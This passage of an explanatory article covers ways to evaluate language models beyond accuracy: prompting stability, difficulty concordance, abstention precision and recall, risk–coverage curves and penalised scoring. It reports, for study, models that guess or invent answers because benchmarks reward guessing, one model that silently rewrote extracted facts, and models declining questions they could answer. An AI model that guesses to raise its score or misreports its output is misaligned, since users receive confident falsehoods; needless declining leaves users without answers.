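The second is prompting stability, the chance that a response stays in the same group when the wording changes. For correctness, s₁ is the share of correct responses that are still correct when the same question is asked with a randomly redrawn wording, and s₂ is the share of the other responses that are still not correct after the same change. Stability is the average of s₁ and s₂.

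Suppose there are two questions, each with two wordings. The model gets the first question right in both wordings and the second only in wording 1, so three of the four question-wording pairs are correct. When the wording is redrawn, the two pairs from the first question stay correct, and the third stays correct half the time because the draw may return the same wording. So s₁ = (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.833. The one failed pair stays a failure half the time, so s₂ = 0.5, and the average of s₁ and s₂ is 0.667. This average always lies between 0.5 and 1. Zhou and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 100, so 0.667 becomes 33.

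The rescaled figure is the percentage of all the variation in results that comes from differences between questions. The rest comes from wording. If each question has its own success rate across the wordings, and these rates have mean μ and variance V, the figure equals 100 × V/(μ(1 − μ)).

The third quantity is difficulty concordance, which is highest when a model succeeds on everything up to some difficulty and fails on everything beyond it. Its formula comes from Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Let ψ(h) be the share of successes at difficulty h. Then

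Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

They call Ψ the capability, S the spread and 1/S the generality. If a model succeeds on everything up to difficulty Ψ and on nothing harder, then M = Ψ²/2 and the spread is zero. Moving successes from easier to harder questions raises M while Ψ stays the same, so the spread grows. Zhou and colleagues convert generality to a scale of 0 to 100, which works out as

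concordance = 100 / (1 + S)

When the data are in bins, the integrals become sums. Ψ is the sum of each bin's success rate times its width, and M is the same sum with each term also multiplied by the bin's midpoint. Model A has success rates of 98%, 62% and 20% on three levels that each span a third of a scale from 0 to 1. This gives Ψ = 0.6, M = 0.213 and S = 0.258, so the concordance is 79.5.

Concordance depends on the units of difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 100, S would be 25.8 and the same model would score 3.7. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised generality that does not depend on the units. It compares S² with Ψ(q − Ψ), where q is the top of the scale. It is +1 for a perfect step, 0 when success is unrelated to difficulty, and −1 when the model succeeds only on the hardest questions. The table shows both measures for the three invented models, with difficulty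 from 0 to 1.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Prudence | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Concordance, correctness | 79.5 | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Concordance, prudence | 84.0 | 73.6 | 77.9 |
| Normalised generality, correctness | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Normalised generality, prudence | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.84 |

Concordance separates Models A and C, which have identical totals. But its prudence score for Model C is 77.9, which looks quite good for a model whose wrong answers all fall on easy questions. The normalised figure of −0.84 shows the reversal clearly, so it seems the better one to report.

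Perfect concordance is not a realistic standard, since people do not reach it either. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 people, whose normalised generality averaged 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes. On a test of continuing letter series, two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some difficult series but failed easier ones that followed a different pattern. The programs had high capability but were less general than most of the people.

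### When the summaries mislead

An improvement can lower concordance. Suppose a new version of Model A answers 60 of the 100 hard questions correctly instead of 20, and the 40 extra correct answers all replace "I don't know". Accuracy rises from 60% to 73%, and the number of wrong answers stays the same. But the model now answers many hard questions correctly while still failing to do so on 40 of them, so difficulty predicts correctness less well, and the concordance of correctness falls from 79.5 to 75.0. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, so lower concordance in newer models doesn't necessarily mean they became worse on easy questions.

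Concordance also rises with the success rate. A model that gets 90% of questions right at every level of difficulty has a concordance of 77, even though its errors are unrelated to difficulty. Model B's concordance is lower, at 73.6.

Prompting stability can be just as misleading. A model that fails each question in exactly one of its 15 wordings answers every question correctly 93% of the time, but its stability score is 0 because none of the variation comes from differences between questions. A model that gets half the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording scores 100.

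Ultracrepidarianism, the share of wrong answers among responses that are not correct, can double even when the number of wrong answers halves. Suppose one version of a model is 60% correct, 20% avoidant and 20% incorrect, and the next is 90% correct, 0% avoidant and 10% incorrect. The ratio rises from 20/40 = 50% to 10/10 = 100%. The new version never declines to answer when it doesn't know, which is a real fault, but it gives users half as many wrong answers.

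Zhou and colleagues recommend publishing the indicators with a detailed breakdown of the results. The bars should come before the indicators, because each indicator can easily mislead.

### Matching the questions people ask

Weighting by a user's mix of questions works for correct and avoided answers as well as wrong ones. The three invented models have the following results with the earlier mix of 80% easy, 15% medium and 5% hard questions.

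| | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88.7% | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| Model B | 78.8% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Model C | 75.0% | 13.0% | 12.0% |

The models are no longer tied on accuracy. Model A now gives the most right answers as well as the fewest wrong ones, and the reckless Model B gives more right answers than Model C.

Reweighting magnifies the sampling error in whichever bin gets the most weight. Model A's 2.3% depends heavily on one wrong answer among 100 easy questions, and a second would raise it to 3.1%. The Wilson interval for one error in 100 runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the weighted figure could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 5.9% even if the medium and hard results were exact. Model A would still lead Model C throughout that range, but the results don't support a claim that it stays below 3%. If the users' mix is known in advance, this error can be reduced by putting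 most of the test questions in the bins where most of the users' questions will fall.

The calculation also assumes that users' easy questions resemble the benchmark's easy questions. If the benchmark consists of sums and users ask about train times, no set of weights will make the estimate accurate.

### Asking the same question again

Two models can both get 2% of easy questions wrong in a single run but differ in whether their errors repeat. Suppose one fails the same 2% of questions every time, while the other has a 2% chance of failing any question each time it answers. After ten runs, the first has failed 2% of the questions at least once and the second about 18%. Users can catch most of the second model's errors by asking again and comparing the answers, but the first model will repeat its mistakes.

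A model's average score can stay stable across runs even when it passes some tasks in one run and fails them in another. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well language models operate particle physics software, repeated its tasks five times with ten models. The average scores barely moved, with a typical standard deviation of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 49 of the 280 combinations of a model and a task, the model passed in some runs and failed in others.

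Some of this variation can come from the grader. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a language model judged the same responses twice with the same instructions. The overall score changed by about a point, but the verdict changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Anyone who reports results for individual questions or small bins should therefore grade one fixed set of responses twice, to see how much of the instability comes from the model under test rather than the grader.

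When a model attempts each task k times, pass@k is the share of tasks at which it succeeds at least once, and pass^k is the share at which it succeeds every time. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a finding by Mehta (2025) that an agent's success rate can drop from 60% on one run to 25% when it must succeed on all eight runs. If the agent had the same 60% chance at every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on fewer than 2% of them. If it always succeeded at the same tasks, the figure would stay at 60%. The 25% result suggests that the agent can nearly always do some tasks and succeeds inconsistently at many more.

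Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as (2p − 1)². According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the formula in their preprint used an estimate of variance that is slightly too large for this purpose, so every task on which the runs were not unanimous scored 0. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five scored the same as one with evenly split results. The corrected formula gives four successes out of five a score of 0.36.

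The corrected results also show why consistency should be reported alongside accuracy. The agent at the bottom of Princeton's table is right only 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it fails regularly. An agent with 80.0% accuracy has a consistency of 0.85, and one with 50.3% accuracy has 0.55. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable overall.

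Some models fail whole runs. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, with three runs each, on extracting eight facts about each of 60 examination questions from a document. Among completed runs, the median model got 99.2% of the questions entirely right. Counting failed runs as zero lowered the median to 66.7%. GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made no mistakes in the runs they completed, but each failed completely in one or two of its three runs.

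Those failures were refusals or runs that produced no output, so they count as avoidant in the three-outcome scheme, and nobody would have mistaken them for good work. GPT-5.5, by contrast, finished every run in about the same time but got only 25.6% of the questions entirely right, largely because it shortened or rewrote one of the eight facts. Zhang and colleagues put reliability ahead of accuracy when judging whether a tool is fit for use, but GPT-5.5's consistent errors are arguably worse than a refusal for someone who doesn't check the output.

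Three runs can show that a model sometimes fails, but they are too few to measure how often. A model that fails one run in ten will have no failures in three runs 73% of the time. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each of its data science prompts about 100 times. Even with no failures in 100 runs of a prompt, the failure rate on that prompt could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

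Rewording a prompt is a stricter test than repeating it, because real users rarely phrase a request in the same way. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 541 instructions whose results a program can check, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words, and made ten related prompts for each. Their measure, reliable@10, counts an instruction as passed only if the model satisfies all ten. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 95.9% on the original instructions. Its reliable@10 was about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%, but still the highest of the 46 models. The smallest Qwen3 model had a relative drop of 61.8%. The two measures also rank some models differently; Gemma 3 27B, for example, was 17th on accuracy but 7th on reliable@10.

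Some of that loss comes from harder tasks rather than sensitivity to wording. Some of the ten prompts change the task, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which is harder to satisfy, and others add a requirement. A model could fail these because they are more difficult, even if it is consistent. The prompts that only rephrase the original are the fairest measure of stability, and Dong and colleagues report them separately. Princeton's tracker has a similar measure for agents, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96 when only the phrasing of the instructions changes. Most of the same agents cope almost perfectly with technical faults such as a tool that stops responding.

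## Checking whether a model avoids the questions it would get wrong

A model can give fewer wrong answers without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and 40% wrong when it answers everything. A programmer then replaces a random 30% of its answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers fall from 40% to 28% of all responses, and prudence rises from 60% to 72%. But correct answers fall in the same proportion, to 42%, and selective accuracy stays at 60%. To judge whether a model declines the right questions, a researcher needs to know how it would have answered the ones it declined.

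### Running each question twice

The most direct way to find out is to put every question to the model twice, once with a prompt that requires an answer and once with a prompt that allows it to decline. The researcher grades the required answers, then sorts the declined questions by whether the required answer was right or wrong. Two ratios summarise the result:

precision of abstention = declined questions with a wrong required answer / all declined questions

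recall of abstention = declined questions with a wrong required answer / all questions with a wrong required answer

The table shows two invented models that are each asked 1,000 questions. Both get 600 right when they have to answer every question, and both decline 300 when they are allowed to. The selective model mostly declines questions it would have got wrong, while the random model declines questions at random.

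| | Selective model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, required answer wrong | 270 | 120 |
| Declined, required answer right | 30 | 180 |
| Answered wrongly | 130 | 280 |
| Answered correctly | 570 | 420 |
| Precision of abstention | 90% | 40% |
| Recall of abstention | 67.5% | 30% |
| Selective accuracy | 81.4% | 60% |

If the model declined questions at random, its precision would equal its error rate when required to answer (here 40%), and its recall would equal the share of questions it declines (30%). Precision and recall mean little without these baselines, since a precision of 80% is no better than chance on a benchmark where a model gets 80% of the questions wrong when required to answer.

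Each ratio is also easy to raise alone. A model that declines every question has a recall of 100%, and one that declines only a single question it would get wrong has a precision of 100%. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses limit precision. If a model declines exactly the four-option questions it knows nothing about, it would have guessed about a quarter of them correctly, so its precision is about 75%.

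Some benchmarks use "precision" and "recall" for a different test. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measures whether models decline questions that have no good answer, so the right response depends on the question and not on what the model knows. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most of its datasets, so they rarely declined answerable questions. Recall, the share of questions they should have declined that they did decline, was lower and did not consistently rise with accuracy. A version of Llama 70B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 had the highest average accuracy, 0.81, but a recall of 0.46, while OpenAI's o1 had an accuracy of 0.80 and a recall of 0.66. A model could do well on this test and still guess at every obscure question that has an answer.

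### When the answers change between runs

The paired test assumes that the answer a model gives when required to answer is the one it would have given if it had not declined. This is only roughly true, because allowing the model to decline changes the prompt, which can change the answer.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues of Google DeepMind and Princeton University tested GPT-4o with and without the option to decline. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7% right. When it could decline, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Its selective accuracy, the share of answered questions it got right, was 69.1%. That was only 5.4 points higher than when it had to answer, although it declined more than half of the questions.

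If no answers had changed, the declined questions would include 337 that GPT-4o could answer (637 − 300) and 229 that it could not (363 − 134). Precision would then be 229/566, or 40%, barely above the 36% expected from random declining. But GPT-4o kept the same top choice as in the required run in only 82.0% of cases. If 18% of the 434 answers it gave in the other run had changed, the precision could be anywhere from 27% to 54%, depending on whether the changes turned right answers into wrong ones or the reverse. A researcher therefore has to match the replies question by question to measure precision.

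Matching does not remove the problem entirely. Moon compared the questions that small open models declined with an equal number selected using a score called P(True). To get this score, the researcher shows the model its own answer in a fresh chat, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability that the model assigns to "yes". Per 100 abstentions, the questions the models declined included, on average, 6.8 more that they would have answered correctly than the questions selected using P(True). Two ways of allowing for changed answers changed this difference to 1.3 and 14.8.

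One of Moon's checks uses only the questions whose answers stayed the same. This is simple but probably removes many of the questions the model is least sure of, where judging well when to decline matters most. Running the required prompt several times avoids that loss. Each declined question then counts towards precision by the share of those runs in which the model answered it wrongly, so a question it gets wrong in three runs out of five counts as 0.6.

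### Ranking answers by confidence

The paired test measures a model only at the level of caution its prompt produces. A developer can often adjust that level by attaching a confidence score to each answer and withholding those below a cut-off. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls the general approach selective classification and traces it to work by Chow in 1957. The paper describes a system by its coverage and its risk, which is the average loss on the cases it answers. If every wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, risk is i/(c + i), or 1 minus selective accuracy.

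Lowering risk usually means lowering coverage. To plot this trade-off as a risk–coverage curve, a researcher ranks a model's answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The table lists these error rates for two invented models that each gave ten answers, four of them wrong.

| Coverage | Model D: next answer | Model D: error so far | Model E: next answer | Model E: error so far |
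|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 20% | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 30% | right | 0% | wrong | 33% |
| 40% | wrong | 25% | right | 25% |
| 50% | right | 20% | right | 20% |
| 60% | right | 17% | right | 17% |
| 70% | wrong | 29% | right | 14% |
| 80% | right | 25% | wrong | 25% |
| 90% | wrong | 33% | wrong | 33% |
| 100% | wrong | 40% | wrong | 40% |

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would stay near 40% at every coverage. A perfect ranking would put all four errors last, keeping the curve at zero up to 60% coverage.

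El-Yaniv and Wiener were most interested in the end of the curve where the error rate is zero. They studied an idealised setting where some rule classifies every case correctly and the system has to find it from examples. Even in that setting, a system that must guarantee no errors may have to reject every case if it has infinitely many possible rules to choose from. Language models answer far messier questions, so a guarantee of no errors at a useful coverage deserves some suspicion.

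### Equal coverage, and what the area hides

Selective accuracy tends to rise as a model answers fewer questions, so comparing models at different coverages doesn't separate how often they decline from how well they choose which questions to decline. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions with a selective accuracy of 43.5%, and o4-mini answered 97.4% with 21.1%. This difference doesn't show that GPT-5-mini was better at spotting its errors. If o4-mini had reached the same coverage by declining only questions it got wrong, it would have kept all its correct answers, 20.6% of the questions, and its selective accuracy would have been 56%. If it had declined questions at random, its selective accuracy would have stayed at 21%. Estimating its actual selective accuracy at that coverage requires ranking its answers by confidence.

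*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two fair ways to compare models. The first is to fix the coverage and find the model with the lowest error rate. At 70% coverage, Model E's error rate is 14% and Model D's is 29%. The second is to set a maximum acceptable error rate and find the model with the highest coverage. With a maximum of 20%, Model E can answer 70% of the questions and Model D can answer 60%.

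Researchers who do not want to pick a single coverage level often report the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better. For ten answers, this is roughly the average of the ten error rates, which is 0.189 for Model D and 0.208 for Model E. Model D therefore has the better area, but the area does not show that the curves cross and that Model E is clearly better at 70% coverage.

The area also gives great weight to errors near the top of the ranking, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. An error in first place raises the error rate at every coverage, and raises it most at low coverage, where few other answers are counted. With ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the area and an error in last place adds 0.010. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 7,500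 times as much as one in last place.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of errors at each coverage by the total number of questions, including the declined ones. This "generalized risk" is the same as i, the share of incorrect responses. The area under its curve is 0.14 for both models, so Model D no longer leads. In the researchers' tests, using generalized risk changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of six datasets.

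Their measure seems the better default because it counts the wrong answers that users would receive, though someone who thinks confident errors are especially harmful might still prefer the older one. The full curve should accompany either measure, because both give every coverage level equal weight and few services will ever run at a level as low as 10%.

### Errors that remain on easy questions

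A cut-off that limits overall error can leave most of the remaining errors where users least expect them. Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of a model's answers to be wrong and picks a cut-off that achieves this on 500 easy and 500 hard questions.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required answers wrong | 40 | 300 | 340 |
| Declined, required answer wrong | 10 | 298 | 308 |
| Declined, required answer right | 10 | 22 | 32 |
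| Answered wrongly | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Answered correctly | 450 | 178 | 628 |
| Error rate on answered questions | 6.3% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Precision of abstention | 50% | 93% | 91% |
| Recall of abstention | 25% | 99% | 91% |

The cut-off removes only a quarter of the errors on easy questions, even though overall precision and recall are both high, at 91%, and the error rate is within the limit. Of the 32 errors that remain, 30 are on easy questions. This can happen when a model is confident about nearly every question that looks simple, including the few it gets wrong.

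Moros-Daval says earlier work on rejection rules, which decide when to withhold a model's answer, focused on overall correctness without distinguishing questions that users find trivial from ones they find challenging. She proposes judging a cut-off by whether it creates a "safe operating area", in which users who ask straightforward questions receive either a correct answer or "I don't know". The proposal is a two-page outline of doctoral research and gives no error rates, so it does not show that any cut-off achieves this.

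The criterion also needs a minimum coverage, since a model that declined every easy question would otherwise satisfy it. Reporting precision, recall and coverage for each level of difficulty, as in the table, would show whether a model does this.

A developer could respond by setting a stricter confidence cut-off for easy questions. This requires estimating each question's difficulty when the user asks it, so features that a program can count, such as the number of carries in a sum, are more useful than survey ratings. A stricter cut-off also works only if the model's confidence is lower for wrong answers to easy questions than for correct ones. If its confidence is the same for both, the model will withhold more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Checking that the change worked takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 2% of answers to easy questions are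 wrong requires at least 150 such answers with no errors.

### Does confidence determine what a model declines?

Models may already use something like confidence when they decline, in which case an external cut-off would only repeat their own decisions. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by recording GPT-4o's confidence when it had to answer, then using it to predict which questions the model would decline when allowed to. They mainly measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, adjusted to be closer to the actual success rate.

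A 10-point rise in confidence cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. This effect was about ten times as large as that of any other factor tested, including the question's difficulty and wording. Difficulty here meant GPT-4o's own failure rate over 20 runs with the options shuffled, so the result does not show whether people would expect the model to decline those questions.

They then altered the internal activity of a different model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured the difference between its activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and its activity on questions where that preference was weak, then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

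This is good evidence that the activity they altered controls abstention, but it is less clear that the activity represents confidence. They defined the contrast partly by the probability the model gave to the "abstain" option, so the intervention may have raised or lowered that probability directly. The accuracy figures are another reason for doubt. Selective accuracy fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% while coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, so Gemma at its most cautious setting declined many questions that it could have answered correctly.

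Even in GPT-4o, abstention followed confidence only loosely. On a separate set of questions, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. When confidence separates right from wrong answers that well, abstaining below a strict cut-off should have raised selective accuracy by far more than 5.4 points. The prompt may have weakened the link, since it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The researchers also left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analyses because it abstained only 4% of the time, so their conclusion covers models that abstain fairly readily.

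Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less evidence that models act on their confidence. They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models still answered almost every question at the highest penalties. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

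Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and withheld answers whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten stayed below zero, the score for declining every question, because stated confidence on this benchmark was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, and the typical gap between its confidence and accuracy was 50 points.

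The two studies may be compatible because they asked different questions. Kumaran and colleagues asked which questions a model declines, and Wang and colleagues asked whether it declines more when errors cost more. Confidence could influence which questions a model declines, while the wording of the prompt largely determines how many. Moon's results fit this reading, since prescribing the form of the reply changed abstention far more than changing the stated threshold did. But Kumaran and colleagues got GPT-4o to abstain more by telling it to decline below a stated level of confidence, so explicit instructions have some effect in some models. GPT-4o then declined too often. When told to decline below 46% confidence, it was as likely to decline as to answer at 80% confidence.

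### Trained abstention against a confidence cut-off

Developers can train a model to decline questions itself or have a separate component decide. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared these options on Qwen3-14B, using 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The simplest method was a cut-off on P(True), adjusted with 500 graded answers. Another used a "selector", a copy of the model trained further on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer is right. They also trained the answering model itself in four ways, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones.

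With a cut-off of 65%, the P(True) filter answered 40% of the questions and the selector answered 41%, so their error rates can be compared fairly. The filter got 23.0% of its answers wrong, and the selector got 16.2% wrong. With a cut-off of 85%, the filter answered two of the 2,000 questions, while the selector answered 20.9% and got 11.3% of those wrong. Adjusting the original P(True) score with the selector's 8,000 training labels brought no improvement, so the selector's advantage came from ranking the answers better.

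Training the answering model gave less consistent results. Averaged over both cut-offs, the best of the four versions answered 27.6% of the questions and got 22.1% of those wrong, compared with 30.9% and 14.5% for the selector. Results varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not show that any of the training choices they compared helped.

The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, another set of questions. With a cut-off of 85%, its answers should have been wrong less than 15% of the time, but 33.8% of them were. Some of those errors may be grading mistakes, since a partial review found valid answers that the automatic grader had rejected. Moon had similar trouble with a cut-off on P(True). After adjustment on TriviaQA, Moon answered 29% of the questions from another dataset at a 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by declining them all.

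Moon's results also show why methods should be compared at equal coverage. At a 50% threshold, the cut-off scored clearly better than prompting the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain", but it answered 46% of the questions, while the prompted models answered 7%. At the same coverage, the cut-off was only 2 to 4 points more accurate, which could be due to chance. Most of its advantage probably came from answering more questions rather than from better choosing which to answer.

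One practical advantage of a cut-off outside the model is that an unrelated instruction can't switch it off. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3 to decline when its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the model answered 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 90% after Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

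## Setting a penalty for wrong answers

Anyone who uses a confidence cut-off has to choose a number, such as the 65% or 85% in the experiments by Terven and colleagues. The right number depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. A scoring rule can express this as a penalty, and its size determines how much confidence a model should need to answer.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average

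p − (1 − p) × k

The expected score from answering is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If k = t/(1 − t), the condition becomes p > t, so a model gets the highest expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the confidence threshold t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of an answer with an 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
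| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 |

Ordinary accuracy is the case t = 0, where guessing never lowers the score. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its average score is slightly above the zero it would get for not answering. At t = 0.5, the same guess loses 0.99 points on average.

The rule is much older than language models. Moon credits it to Chow, whose 1970 work showed that the best policy is to answer only when the probability of being correct exceeds a threshold set by the penalties. Exams have also used negative marks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. With five options, deducting a quarter of a mark is enough to cancel out the expected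 gain from blind guessing, and this corresponds to t = 0.2. Someone who wants answers only when the model is at least 75% sure needs a penalty twelve times as large.

An exam can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for a blank. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p > t, as before, and the average score is c + ta. This average equals accuracy when t = 0 and approaches prudence, c + a, as t approaches 1.

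If U is the score with a penalty and R is the score with partial credit, then

R = t + (1 − t) × U

The two scales always rank models in the same order, but the gaps between models are smaller on R when t is high. In one of Moon's comparisons at t = 0.9, two ways of deciding when to abstain differed by 0.063 on the penalty scale and by 0.006 on R. A reader who sees only the R figure may think the choice hardly matters.

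### Penalised scores for the three models

At t = 0.75, each wrong answer cancels three correct ones, and the invented Models A, B and C score as follows.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0.40 | −0.60 | −1.60 | −0.60 |
| Model C | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The penalty separates the reckless Model B from Models A and C. But A and C get the same score under any penalty, because they have the same totals of correct and wrong answers. The columns for easy, medium and hard questions show how they differ, so the breakdown by difficulty is still needed alongside a penalty.

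A larger penalty for errors on easy questions would separate Model A from Model C. If the penalty were 9 points for an error on an easy question and 3 for any other error, Model A would score 0.43 and Model C would score 0.15. But people would then have to agree on several penalties instead of one, and they can get the same information from the breakdown without doing so.

A model that declines every question scores zero on the penalty scale, so a model with a negative score would have done better by declining them all. A model's score is negative exactly when its selective accuracy is below t, as Model B's 60% is here.

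People who disagree about the penalty may still agree about which model is better. If one model has more correct answers and also more wrong ones, the two models tie when the penalty is

k = (difference in c) / (difference in i)

On SimpleQA, o4-mini had 4.6 points more correct answers than GPT-5-mini and 56.0 points more wrong ones, so the break-even penalty is 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08. GPT-5-mini scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a twelfth of the credit for a correct one. A model with more correct answers and fewer wrong ones scores higher at every penalty, so there is no break-even point.

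Large penalties also magnify the effect of mistakes in the benchmark. A model that answered every SimpleQA question and was marked wrong only on the roughly 3% that are flawed would score 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70 at t = 0.9. Grading errors also matter, since marking a correct answer as wrong lowers the model's total by 10 points at that threshold. The grader audits described earlier are therefore more important for a penalised score than for plain accuracy.

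### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scoring is a main reason language models still make things up. Their argument starts with pretraining. A model cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns in other text. They expect a model with only pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

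Further training could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't have the answer. But developers tune and compare their models on benchmarks where an abstention scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Suppose two models can each answer 60% of the questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the rest, while the other guesses and gets a tenth of them right. The guessing model ranks higher, with an accuracy of 64% compared with 60%, even though 36% of its responses are wrong and the abstaining model gives no wrong answers.

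Researchers have built benchmarks that test for made-up answers, but Kalai and colleagues think these achieve little while the influential benchmarks still reward guessing. Nine of the ten benchmarks they surveyed, including GPQA, the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks.

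OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the preprint, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real-world questions are unanswerable. It says that models can still avoid making up answers by abstaining.

The argument's arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim that benchmarks cause the guessing is less certain, because the preprint does not compare models trained under different scoring rules. Other pressures also encourage guessing, such as the training against hedged answers that Zhou and colleagues describe. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions when most leaderboards gave no credit for declining, so developers do not always follow the incentive.

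### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the prompt. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, followed by the points for correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". (The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The version they published in *Nature* in 2026 uses the partial-credit scale. According to Moon, its prompt includes an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below t, and the rule that an abstention earns t. An evaluation whose prompt includes the scoring rule has an open rubric.

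If a model is not told the penalty for wrong answers, its developer has to guess how strict the benchmark will be. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one answers when it is more than 50% sure and the other only when it is more than 90% sure. The first will score higher under a mild penalty and the second under a harsh one. If the prompt states the confidence threshold t, a single model can adjust its caution and perform best at every threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Researchers can test for it by comparing the shares of correct and wrong answers at several values of t, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

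"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding instructions that state the penalty for wrong answers to established benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, and not only to new tests of made-up answers. Simply asking a model to be honest is often not enough. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The *Nature* paper includes a case study of four frontier models. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the paper's code, the notebook sends all the SimpleQA questions to the models with different abstention instructions and grades the replies with the SimpleQA grading prompt. Moon reports that the models abstained more as t rose, but that all four scored below always abstaining at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at t = 0.75 must therefore have been right,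 and fewer than 90% at t = 0.9.

SimpleQA is hard by design, so low accuracy on it is expected. But its difficulty does not justify negative scores, because a model can always avoid them by declining to answer.

### Do models follow the threshold?

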